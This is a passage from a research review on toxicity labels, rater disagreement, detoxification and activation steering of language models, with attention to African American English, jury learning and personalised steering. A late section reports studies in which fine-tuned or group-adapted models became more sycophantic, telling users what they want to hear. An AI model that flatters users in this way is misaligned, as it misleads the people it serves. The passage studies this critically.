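| Barnhart and colleagues | No, fine-tuning only | No | AAE and racial terms | Partly, one and three epochs |
| Abbas and colleagues | No, fine-tuning that adds toxicity | No | AAE | Yes, several amounts of harmful data |
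| Haq and Saldías | No, finished models only | No | AAE, Singlish and stated identity | No |

The study by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues would be the easiest to extend. In GPT-2 medium, their method and DPO reached nearly the same toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, 0.206 and 0.224, though these scores came from Perspective. Measuring both models' loss on harmless tweets in AAE and WAE would take little computing power. This would compare fine-tuning aimed at hidden states with fine-tuning aimed at outputs. Including steering in the comparison would also require a steering vector computed from the same pairs.

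## Training experiments on majority votes, averages and preserved disagreement

Researchers have tried many alternatives to the majority vote, because changing the rule that turns several raters' answers into one label is cheaper than hiring new raters. An invented example shows what these alternatives can and can't fix.

### Two posts and a hundred raters

Suppose 20 members of a group and 80 outsiders rate two posts. One is a veiled insult, which 80% of the members but only 10% of the outsiders flag as toxic. The other is a harmless remark in the group's dialect, which 10% of the members and 65% of the outsiders flag. In total, 24 people flag the insult (16 + 8) and 54 flag the harmless remark (2 + 52).

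| Rule | Post A (insult) | Post B (harmless dialect) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 100 raters | 24%, passes | 54%, flagged |
| Jury split evenly between the groups | 45%, passes | 37.5%, passes |
| In-group raters only | 80%, flagged | 10%, passes |
| Toxic if most of *any* group says so | Flagged | Flagged |
| Toxic only if most of *every* group says so | Passes | Passes |

Majority vote wrongly flags the dialect post and misses the insult. An evenly split jury does not flag the dialect post but still misses the insult. The "any group" rule, which resembles the one Oesterling and colleagues suggested, flags the insult but also flags the dialect post, because most outsiders object to it.

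A developer worried about missed insults therefore needs a rule that flags text more readily, while one worried about dialect being mistaken for offensive language needs a stricter threshold for flagging. Using in-group raters' judgments corrects both errors in this example, but only because the example assumes that those raters are right.

If in-group raters have a fraction w of the total weight, the weighted shares are

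A = 0.10 + 0.70w and B = 0.65 − 0.55w.

Post B drops below half once w exceeds 0.27, and post A rises above half once w exceeds 0.57. In-group raters make up a fifth of the pool, so both posts are labeled correctly only if those raters get nearly three times their natural weight.

### Soft labels

A soft label would record 0.24 for the insult and 0.54 for the dialect. Classifiers usually learn from such labels by minimizing the cross-entropy

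L = −[ s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p) ],

where s is the share of raters who flagged the text and p is the classifier's prediction. The loss is smallest at p = s, so the classifier learns to predict the share instead of the winning side. Wulczyn and colleagues found that this improved even predictions of the majority's verdict. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite work in which predicting the shares as a side task helped even with labelling parts of speech, where there is much less room for opinion.

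Soft labels don't solve the problem of the two posts. The harmless remark still scores higher than the insult, so any cut-off low enough to catch the insult also catches the remark. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) objects to soft labels because they show how many people disagree but not who.

Soft labels can reduce or increase the bias in a steering direction. The 1,000 comments in the earlier example include 40 toxic and 160 harmless comments in dialect, and 160 toxic and 640 harmless comments in other English. Suppose that 90% of raters flag each toxic comment and 10% flag each harmless comment in other English. A soft version of difference in means weights each comment by s, the share of raters who flag it, in the toxic average and by 1 − s in the non-toxic average. The table shows how far each direction then tilts from toxicity towards dialect, assuming the toxicity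 and dialect vectors are equally long and at right angles.

| Raters who flag each harmless dialect comment | Tilt with majority vote | Tilt with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 45° | 26° |
| 40% | 0° | 18° |
| 10% | 0° | 0° |

When most raters misread the dialect, majority vote records their mistake as certain, while soft labels give it less weight. But soft labels also preserve the mistake when only a large minority makes it, whereas majority vote would discard it. Using raters who don't misread the dialect removes the bias with either method.

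### A separate output for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues postponed the majority vote until after training. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each checked for hate speech by about three of 18 raters. Their classifier used BERT to turn each post into a list of numbers, then predicted each rater's verdict with a separate small output layer. Each rating trained that rater's output layer and the layers shared by all raters. For a new post, the classifier predicted all 18 verdicts and took the majority vote.

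This approach predicted the raters' actual majority verdict slightly better than a classifier trained on majority votes, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hateful posts caught. Training took only about two minutes longer. Eighteen separate classifiers took seven times as long to train, and they scored only 53.5 because some raters had labelled too few posts.

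The classifier's mistakes changed more than its score. The share of flags that were correct rose from 50% to 59%, but the share of hateful posts caught fell from 69% to 60%. The two classifiers disagreed on 1,945 posts. In 58% of these cases, only the standard classifier flagged the post, and a majority of raters had called it harmless. Most of the posts in that 58% contained slurs or words for social groups.

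Keeping raters' judgments separate might therefore reduce false alarms about identity terms. But the new classifier also flagged fewer posts overall, and a standard classifier with a stricter cut-off might have avoided many of the same false alarms. The new classifier raised some false alarms of its own on posts that mention social groups.

On a second dataset, in which 82 raters labelled emotions in Reddit posts, the separate outputs did better than majority-vote training on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only raters with at least 1,000 ratings, the separate outputs did better on four, though the score ranges still overlapped. This suggests that the method needs many ratings from each person. Crowdsourced datasets rarely have that many per person, and some have thousands of raters.

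Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested clustering raters who tend to agree and giving each cluster one output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this approach beat both majority-vote training and a separate model for each rater, and used less computation than the separate models. Clustering could still hide a small in-group's judgments if its members end up in a cluster of mostly outsiders.

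Separate outputs let a developer change the voting rule without retraining. They also indicate which posts people will disagree about, so a website could send those posts to a moderator. But the researchers warn against giving less weight to raters who often dissent, because this could improve predictions of the majority's verdict while suppressing the judgments the method was meant to preserve.

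### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, a developer decides whose predicted judgments count. Gordon and colleagues started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of about 17,000. Their model, which works like a film recommender, learns a numerical description of each comment, rater and demographic group, and combines these descriptions to predict how a particular person would rate a new comment.

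The developer then fills 12 jury seats, for instance with six women and six men. The system draws people who fit this description from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median jury's verdict, so a few badly predicted jurors have little influence.

It can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. In the example of the two posts, a jury of six in-group members and six outsiders would on average pass the insult, with 45% of its members objecting. Replacing one outsider with an in-group member raises this to 51%, so the new jury would flag the insult. It would still pass the dialect.

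The model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. The improvement was larger for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. Most of the overall improvement came from information about individual raters. A version given only their demographic groups had an error of 0.81, which fits the finding that demographics explain little about any one person's ratings.

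Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed those designed by 16 of them. These juries included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset would supply. They reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments on which raters disagreed more than usual.

The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury. The juries' verdicts came from the new model, while the verdicts they were compared with came from the standard classifier, so some reversals could be due to the change of model. Running the new model with the dataset's original mix of raters would separate the two effects. The figure also doesn't show whether the juries corrected cases where dialect was wrongly flagged as toxic.

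A later test of jury learning was less favourable. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other methods on five datasets. Jury learning often came second, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues had used. One possible reason is that jury learning relies on information about individual raters, and only 40% of the raters in that dataset overlapped between the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets.

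Xu, Derricks and colleagues proposed a network that chooses among several specialized parts based partly on the rater's demographics. It beat every other method for every demographic group on the toxicity data, but did worse on the chatbot conversations from DICES, where a fine-tuned Llama model came first. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that demographics added little once a model had a rater's survey answers and earlier ratings.

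### Protecting the worst-off group

These classifiers only predict ratings. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied a similar idea to language models that learn from a reward model. They showed that a single reward model fitted to everyone's preferences learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences, with each group's share of the population as its weight. Under their assumptions, the distance between this model's parameters and those that would suit a particular group is at least

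ε(1 − η) / (4D).

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's, and D is the limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer. The bound is highest for small groups with distinctive preferences.

In an experiment with two groups of equal size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 70.4% accuracy and the second group's with 66.8%. When the second group was ten times as large as the first, accuracy fell to 42.0% for the first group, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 71.6% for the second.

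Their remedy has two stages. An algorithm first sorts people by their choices: it assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts them, retrains each model on its members, and repeats. The language model then learns to maximize

min over groups u of E[ rᵤ(answer) ] − β KL(π, π₀),

where rᵤ is group u's reward and the KL term penalizes moving far from the original model. At each step, training favours whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward.

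Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, a small open model, with three pairs of groups. GPT-4, applying each group's preferences in turn, rated the new model's answers above the original's between 54.5% and 60% of the time. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the figures were 54% to 56% for the larger groups and 45% to 46% for the smaller ones.

GPT-4 also simulated the people, so the experiment shows that the method can serve sharply different artificial groups. Sorting real raters would be harder, since members of the same demographic group often disagree. The test used only 50 prompts, too few to draw much from differences of a few points. *MPO* (2025) describes the method as having "notable practical limitations" and proposes an alternative that combines models after training.

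Protecting the worst-off group can also mean going against the in-group's judgment. In the two-post example, a group's satisfaction can be measured by the share of its members who agree with each decision, averaged over the posts. If a model flags only the insult, 85% of in-group raters and 22.5% of outsiders are satisfied. If it passes both posts, 55% of in-group raters and 62.5% of outsiders are satisfied. The objective ranks the second policy higher because its less satisfied group is better off, so the insult stays up.

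### Training language models on real ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained language models on human ratings and varied the rule for combining them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, 5,475 of them for toxicity.

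The researchers chose prompts about gender, many of them provocative, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a response was toxic. Each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs had 3.1 raters on average, and the raters of a pair gave different answers about 85% of the time.

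Ali and colleagues turned the toxicity ratings into labels in five ways and used DPO to fine-tune seven open models, of 1 to 14 billion weights, on each set of labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 (not toxic) to 1. The table gives the average change in score from the original models. The numbers of labels are derived from the researchers' description of each set.

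| How ratings became labels | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority vote weakens training by suppressing minority views.

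### Whether the disagreement itself helped

The main comparison is unfair to majority vote because the models trained on every rating had about three times as many labels. The models trained on unanimous pairs had by far the fewest labels and improved the least. Differences in the amount of training data could explain much of the ranking.

Comparing averaging with majority vote gives a cleaner contrast, since both rules produce one label per pair. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority vote, so how ratings are combined seems to matter. Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed or whether anyone did.

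Averaging may have performed better because it discards less information. With about three raters and five possible answers, many votes were tied, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Suppose three people answer "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "strongly agree" when asked whether a response is toxic. Under majority vote, the label could be either extreme. Numbering the answers from 1 to 5 gives an average of 2.7, which rounds to "neutral". The average is a more stable summary, whether or not the dissenter is right.

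The result for random ratings supports this reading. Picking one rating at random keeps minority opinions in the dataset about as often as people hold them, while majority vote removes many of them. If minority opinions made the difference, random picking should have beaten majority vote, but it did slightly worse. Random picking is also noisy, so this doesn't prove that minority opinions are useless. A better test would give every rule the same number of training examples and enough raters per response to make ties rare.

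The experiment also compared models trained on men's and women's ratings. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. The difference between averaging and majority vote was about twice as large, at 0.071, so for these models the aggregation rule mattered more than the raters' gender.

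Neither race nor politics significantly predicted toxicity ratings in this study, but Black participants and conservatives rated the responses as more emotionally aware than white participants and liberals did. Models trained on white or liberal participants' ratings of emotional awareness then scored nearly 0.05 higher on it. GPT-4o-mini also assigned these scores, so the difference may reflect which participants' judgments of emotional awareness are closest to the grader's.

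Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. The change was −0.242 with five points, −0.225 with three and −0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point scale. For the two-point scale they also dropped neutral answers, so that version again had less data. People asked a yes-or-no question from the start might also answer differently.

In a final comparison, the researchers trained models for low toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has a model write several answers and reinforces the ones that score above their average, lowered it by 0.020. The training method can therefore matter at least as much as the aggregation rule.

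Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time. This reasonably supports the large differences, but the scores could still be systematically wrong for particular kinds of text.

More importantly, a model can become less toxic without becoming less biased. Ali and colleagues didn't measure how the models handle dialect, and all their prompts concerned gender. A model can lower its toxicity score by avoiding insults about women or by avoiding women as a topic, much as the 2021 models became worse at predicting harmless text about minorities. Averaging also wouldn't protect a dialect that most raters misread. In the two-post example, averaging still gives the harmless remark a higher toxicity score than the insult.

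### Prejudiced raters

A common objection to preserving every view is that some are prejudiced. Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist beliefs were less offended by anti-Black posts, and a dataset that keeps all ratings includes theirs. Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

The problem is worse for methods that find groups automatically. An algorithm that sorts people by their choices cannot distinguish a misunderstood minority from a bloc that dislikes that minority. If the bloc is the least satisfied group, an objective that protects the worst-off group will train the model to favour the bloc. A rule that flags whatever any group finds toxic would let the same bloc censor a dialect.

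One reply is to weight raters by how much a text concerns them or how well they understand it. Gordon and colleagues recommend choosing relevant and qualified jurors, and their system can change the jury to suit the comment, such as by including more women when the comment is about women. Similarly, seven of the moderators in their study gave relevant experience or knowledge as a reason for giving a group more or less say, and six mentioned marginalization or past harm.

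Developers can apply this idea while keeping majority vote. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety benchmark for six Asian countries and territories. Three local raters judged each response in a sample of the models' responses, and their majority vote decided the label. The researchers used these labels to train and test an automated judge. In the two-post example, a majority of in-group raters would judge both posts correctly, and choosing different raters changes the outcome more than replacing the vote would.

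It is hard to decide whose judgments should count, though. A comment about transgender athletes and women's sport concerns at least two groups, which may judge it differently. Members of the same group also disagree, and they can be prejudiced against other groups. The measured benefit of using in-group labels can also be small. In ModelCitizens, training on them barely beat training on a majority vote of in-group and out-group annotators. Gordon and colleagues want organizations to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it. They claim only that this makes the process fairer, and they warn that companies might use a jury to avoid responsibility for their decisions.

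Developers could also write the norms down. They could tell raters that dialect features are not toxic in themselves and that contempt for a racial group is toxic even if the rater agrees with it. Or they could give such principles directly to a model, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI, where a model critiques and revises its own answers using a written list. Ali and colleagues object that principles fixed in advance bypass human disagreement and can impose a narrow set of values. That is a fair criticism of who writes the list, but people can read and dispute a written rule more easily than a prejudice hidden in thousands of votes.

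Weighting raters by their standing works best for correcting misreadings, since speakers of a dialect know things that other raters don't. A written norm is better for handling a rater who understands an anti-Black post and approves of it, because that rater doesn't lack knowledge.

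## Experiments that steer to a dialect, a group or a single user

Most ways of combining ratings produce one standard for everyone, but a developer could instead adapt the model to whoever is using it. Steering can do this with few extra resources, because all users can share the same weights and only the added vector differs. Steering might also undo some of the harm from biased labels, since reversing a vector that pushes a model away from a dialect pushes the model back toward it.

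### Steering a model towards AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* presents the most direct attempt to make models continue African American English in the same dialect. The researchers tested six models with 14 to 70 billion weights. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

For each layer, the dialect direction v̂ is the average difference in activation between 7,000 AAE tweet openings and their standard English translations, scaled to length 1. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote the translations.

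To choose the layers, they added random noise to the model's representation of AAE features such as "ain't". They then restored the clean hidden state at one layer at a time and measured how far this moved the model back towards an AAE continuation. At the four layers with the largest effect, they changed each hidden state h to

h' = h + βwv̂,

where w is that layer's share of the four layers' combined effect and β is the overall strength. This worked better than steering four random layers or the four middle ones.

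For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on continuations from the same 7,000 pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after AAE text, and its perplexity before and after steering.

| Model | AAE chosen, original | AAE chosen, fine-tuned | AAE chosen, steered | Perplexity on AAE | Perplexity on standard English |
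|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 123.9 → 107.4 | 26.7 → 27.9 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 85.8 → 82.8 | 20.6 → 24.6 |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 82.8 → 77.3 | 23.3 → 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 142.8 → 133.0 | 28.1 → 28.3 |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 133.4 → 121.9 | 56.3 → 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 67.7 → 64.1 | 15.5 → 15.7 |

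Steering changed the models' choice of dialect more than fine-tuning on the same pairs did. If that also holds for steering away from a dialect, a toxicity vector that contains some dialect could do more harm than fine-tuning on the same labels. But longer fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also gave steering an advantage over fine-tuning by choosing the steered layers with a preference score much like the ones they used for testing.

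Steering left most of the perplexity gap between AAE and standard English. Llama's perplexity was 4.4 times as high on AAE before steering and 4.1 times as high afterwards. Steering made the models' sentiment labels more consistent across the two dialects. Llama gave the AAE and standard versions of a post the same label (positive, negative or neutral) 65% of the time, up from 51%.

The side effects were small at the chosen strengths, except for a 19% rise in Phi-3's perplexity on standard English. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests changed by no more than sampling error. Stronger steering did more damage. In tuning runs with Phi-4, the multiple-choice score kept improving, and at the highest strength the model chose the AAE continuation 70% of the time. But it got worse at predicting both dialects, with perplexity rising from 122 to 140 on AAE and from 27 to 45 on standard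 English.

Three native AAE speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They found exaggerated or stereotyped AAE in the steered text in 5.1% of pairs, compared with 35.2% for the unsteered text. This is good evidence that the vector captures something AAE speakers recognize as their dialect.

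The vector probably captures more than dialect. One tweet in the data has "bull ish" where the translation has "nonsense", and another capitalizes nearly every word. The vector therefore points partly from tidy, polite, machine-written text towards casual and sometimes vulgar tweets. Some of the models' original preference for standard English may also be a preference for tidy text.

The experiment corrects a preference between dialects but does not test detoxification. The researchers did not steer a detoxified model or measure whether adding the dialect direction makes output more toxic. For the human comparison, they excluded posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms, which are among the posts toxicity raters are most likely to flag.

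The researchers may already have some of the data for such a test. When native speakers checked 2,000 of the tweets, they judged, among other things, whether wording that looks offensive has a harmless meaning in context. The researchers do not report these judgments with their other validation results, but a detoxification experiment needs in-group labels of this kind.

### Steering to one person's sensitivity

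In *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues compared seven methods for adapting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to individuals without changing its weights. Their data came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which people around the world described themselves in a survey in late 2023, then wrote prompts for several language models and rated the answers.

PRISM does not record how sensitive people are to toxicity, so Diaconescu and colleagues inferred it. For user u and a Perspective attribute c, such as insult or threat, they computed

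s(u, c) = Σ d(r) τ(r) / Σ d(r), with d(r) = 1 − rating/100.

The sums cover the answers r that the user rated, and τ(r) is Perspective's score for r on attribute c. Answers the user disliked count more, so the profile is meant to show which kinds of toxicity the user rejects.

The formula's result also depends heavily on which answers the user saw. Suppose one user sees answers with toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.10 and rates them 90 and 0. Another sees answers scoring 0.10 and 0.50 and rates both 50. The first user strongly prefers the less toxic answer but gets a sensitivity of only 0.09, while the second is indifferent and gets 0.30. Subtracting the average toxicity of the answers each user saw would bring the second user's sensitivity to zero and leave the first user's above zero. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure as much as sensitivity.

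The measure of success was the average difference between the six Perspective scores of the steered model's answer and those of the answer the user had rated highest for the same prompt. The table shows how much each method reduced this difference. The last column shows whether the reductions were mainly in the attributes to which each user seemed unusually sensitive, compared with the result when profiles are shuffled among users.

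| Method | Reduction in distance | Targeted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Adding safety instructions and examples to the prompt | 47.4% | Little |
| Steering activations | 34.6% | More |
| Penalizing next words that a toxicity classifier dislikes | 33.6% | More |
| Choosing the best of eight answers (two versions) | 31.2% and 28.5% | More |
| Contrasting a polite and a toxic version of the model | 28.9% | Little |
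| Rewriting the prompt | 28.4% | Little |

### How the activation steering works

Diaconescu and colleagues first computed a direction for the whole population. They took 200 pairs of PRISM answers, each with one answer that a user preferred and one that the same user liked less, and subtracted the average activation on the less-liked answers from the average on the preferred ones. This difference in means represents preference rather than toxicity, so it also reflects other qualities people like, such as helpfulness.

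Next they estimated how each user differs from the population. They fitted a model that gives each user u a short list of coordinates z(u) and each comparison i a list d(i), and predicts

P(u prefers the first answer) = σ(M z(u) · d(i)).

M is the difference between the two ratings, so strong preferences count more. The researchers grouped the answer pairs by the largest coordinate in each comparison and computed a steering direction for each group. A user's personal direction δ(u) is the sum of these directions, weighted by the user's coordinates.

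The vector for a user combines the two:

v(u) = v_pop + γ g(u) δ(u), with g(u) = min(1, ‖z(u)‖/κ).

Here v_pop is the population direction, γ = 5 sets the strength of the personal part, and ‖z(u)‖ is the length of the user's coordinate vector. The method uses this length as a measure of confidence and gives the coordinates full weight once the length reaches κ = 2.5. It adds 0.6 times v(u) at layers 16 to 22 while the model writes the first fifth of each answer.

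A user with no ratings has g(u) = 0 and gets the population's direction. If a user's coordinate list is half as long as the threshold, g(u) and δ(u) are both halved, so the user gets a quarter of the personal adjustment that someone at the threshold gets. Wang and colleagues similarly instructed their language models to predict no difference for a group unless it reads a post differently from everyone else.

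This default avoids guessing from too little data, but it is not neutral. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. A new user who speaks AAE would therefore start with the preferences of people who mostly do not. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that profiles like theirs can pull uncommon ways of speaking towards the average.

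The personal part may also be unreliable for users with many ratings. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so most comparisons were probably judged by only one person. The model then has to estimate both z(u) and d(i) from the same choice, and it can fit that choice without learning anything that applies to other people.

A bachelor's thesis from the same project supports this concern. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026) used an earlier version of the preference model, which reproduced 98.1% of the choices it was trained on. But steering with the personal directions from that model raised the probability of a user's preferred answer more than that of the other answer only 55.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the population direction and 50% for chance. Weights based on Perspective scores reached 59.9%. With a standard error of about 3.6 points, the differences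 are too small to show that any of the personal directions is better than the population direction.

### Personalized, or just milder

Prompting gave the largest reduction, but most of it seems to come from making the model milder for everyone. *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (Florea, 2026) tested this for both prompt-based methods. On Llama, instructions with examples chosen for the user reduced the distance by 50.6%, and the general instruction alone reduced it by 41.1%. The remaining 9.5 points may not come from personalization either, since examples chosen for someone else might have helped as much. Prompt rewriting reduced the distance by 24.4% with the user's own profile and by 22.8% with another user's.

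The safety prompt that helped most with toxicity also lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 63.6% to 29.7% when Florea put it before each question. Guessing would give 25%. In Diaconescu's thesis, activation steering with the population direction left accuracy on the same exam essentially unchanged.

The percentages also make the changes sound larger than they are. In the thesis, which used three Perspective attributes, steering reduced the average distance only from about 0.021 to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the users were not asked whether they noticed.

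A milder answer can be further from what a user wants. One PRISM user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal and preferred an answer that engaged with the claim. Perspective gave that answer a toxicity score of 0.163, compared with 0.118 for the unsteered model's answer. With population steering, the model hedged and its answer scored 0.047, even further from the score of the preferred answer.

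### Results by race and age

Diaconescu and colleagues found that the best method differed between groups. Prompting with examples worked especially well for white and mixed-race users, and penalizing next words worked well for Asian and Hispanic or Latino users. For mixed-race users, rewriting the prompt produced answers further from the ones they had preferred than no intervention did. Results also varied by age, more for activation steering and next-word penalties than for prompting with examples.

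The evaluation used only 200 prompts, so a few unusual prompts could explain a result for a small group. PRISM also covers many countries and records race, not dialect, so these figures are weak evidence about AAE speakers in particular.

Still, individual cases show how rewriting can go wrong. Florea describes a Black user whose prompt was about men falsely accused of sexual harassment. The rewritten prompt kept the topic, but the model responded with a first-person story about being accused of sexual assault. The response's distance from the user's preferred answer rose by 67%. Another rewrite turned "Gay people shouldn't get married" into a statement in favour of marriage for everyone. The new prompt is less hostile, but it reverses the user's opinion instead of asking the model to discuss it.

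### Perspective's bias in every profile

Perspective's scores determine the users' profiles, the target for each prompt and the final result, so the study has the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues describe. Suppose a user gives low ratings to several answers about gay history because they are dull. If Perspective wrongly scores those answers as identity attacks, the profile will record a sensitivity to identity attacks, and a method that follows the profile may steer the model away from mentioning gay people.

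Where a method needed a classifier, Diaconescu and colleagues used Detoxify instead of Perspective to choose words or answers while the model was running, but Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Activation steering is less exposed to this problem because its directions come from people's ratings of whole answers. Perspective's bias therefore affects the method's measured success more than the vector itself.

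Kirk and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of asking the users. They invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 of them talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic Llama model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the other two with DPO on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and one with a learned representation of each user.

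Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but they liked the model adapted to them individually little more than the one trained on everyone's ratings. That may be partly because their preferences had changed in two years. The study measured overall preference, not toxicity, and did not include activation steering, so it can't show whether a personal steering vector would help. It suggests that a diverse pool of raters may provide most of the benefit developers hope to get from personalization.

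### When adapting becomes flattery

Fine-tuning also made the models in Kirk and colleagues' study more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they want to hear. People rewarded sycophancy in short conversations, though it may be bad for them in the long run. For toxicity, the danger is that someone who holds a group in contempt will reward a model for not objecting.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect when models adapt to groups. Using answers to US opinion surveys, they adapted four models to each of 13 groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They did this with a one-line description in the prompt, with ordinary fine-tuning and with DPO.

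The same amount of training increased agreement with some groups more than with others. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B chose the most common answer among Democrats on 54% of questions, up from 38%, and the most common answer among Republicans on 41%, up from 32%.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on questions and posts that did not mention any group membership. One test used 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong. All four models were less supportive of these posters after DPO on Republicans' answers, while three of the four were more supportive after DPO on Democrats' answers. But after DPO on Democrats' answers, all four models also abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them.

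Adapting a model to a group can therefore change how it treats everyone, and not simply by making it more or less flattering. The models were not given the forum authors' politics, so the experiment doesn't show that a model adapted to Democrats flatters Democrats. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a model that has learned a group's views on family or work may judge a quarrel differently, and that difference need not be flattery. Kirk and colleagues' result is more direct evidence of a drawback, but it came from fine-tuning in general, including fine-tuning on everyone's ratings. Neither study tested activation steering.

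Adapting a model to a group can also reintroduce majority voting within that group. Zhao and colleagues' training data treats a group's most common answer as correct and every other answer as wrong. If 40% of a group chooses one option and 35% another, the model learns to reject the second as if nobody in the group had chosen it.

### Whose threshold should apply

A personal profile makes the user the judge of what is offensive. This works well when only the user is affected. In Florea's example, a crime writer accepts descriptions of violence but not insults aimed at social groups, while a teacher using the model with young students wants much stricter limits. But what a model writes often involves a speaker, a reader and a person spoken about, each with a different threshold.

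Suppose an AAE speaker uses a model to edit a post and some readers find the dialect coarse. If the readers' threshold applies, the model will rewrite the post in standard English. Applying the strictest of the three thresholds has the same flaw as flagging whatever any group dislikes, since one objection is enough to trigger a rewrite. The speaker has the best claim to set the threshold, because readers who dislike the dialect can skip the post without changing it for everyone else.

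When text is hostile, the person it describes has a stronger claim to judge it. If a user enjoys jokes that demean Muslims, their profile would allow such jokes. The people with most reason to object may not use the system, in which case no profile represents them. Developers should therefore ask members of the group, especially since outsiders in ModelCitizens often saw more harm than members did. A novelist may still need a bigoted character, so the standard has to distinguish depicting contempt from encouraging it.

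Diaconescu and colleagues propose allowing personalization only within broader safety limits. Diaconescu's thesis raises the question of who has the authority to set those limits. If the general standard already over-flags AAE, personal settings that can only make it stricter won't help AAE speakers. Users would need settings that let them loosen the limits on dialect and swearing, but not on contempt for other people. Perspective scores profanity and identity attack separately, but a classifier that mistakes the word "gay" for an attack will treat some harmless language as contempt.

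When a choice belongs to the user, asking is better than inferring. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study favored methods that let them state their preferences over methods that guess from demographics or past conversations. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. A setting such as "keep my wording" would let them choose, and the developer wouldn't have to guess from a few messages who speaks the dialect.

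A moderator who deletes a post from a public forum imposes one threshold on every reader. If the dispute is only about dialect or swearing, the forum can instead hide the post from readers who have asked not to see such language.
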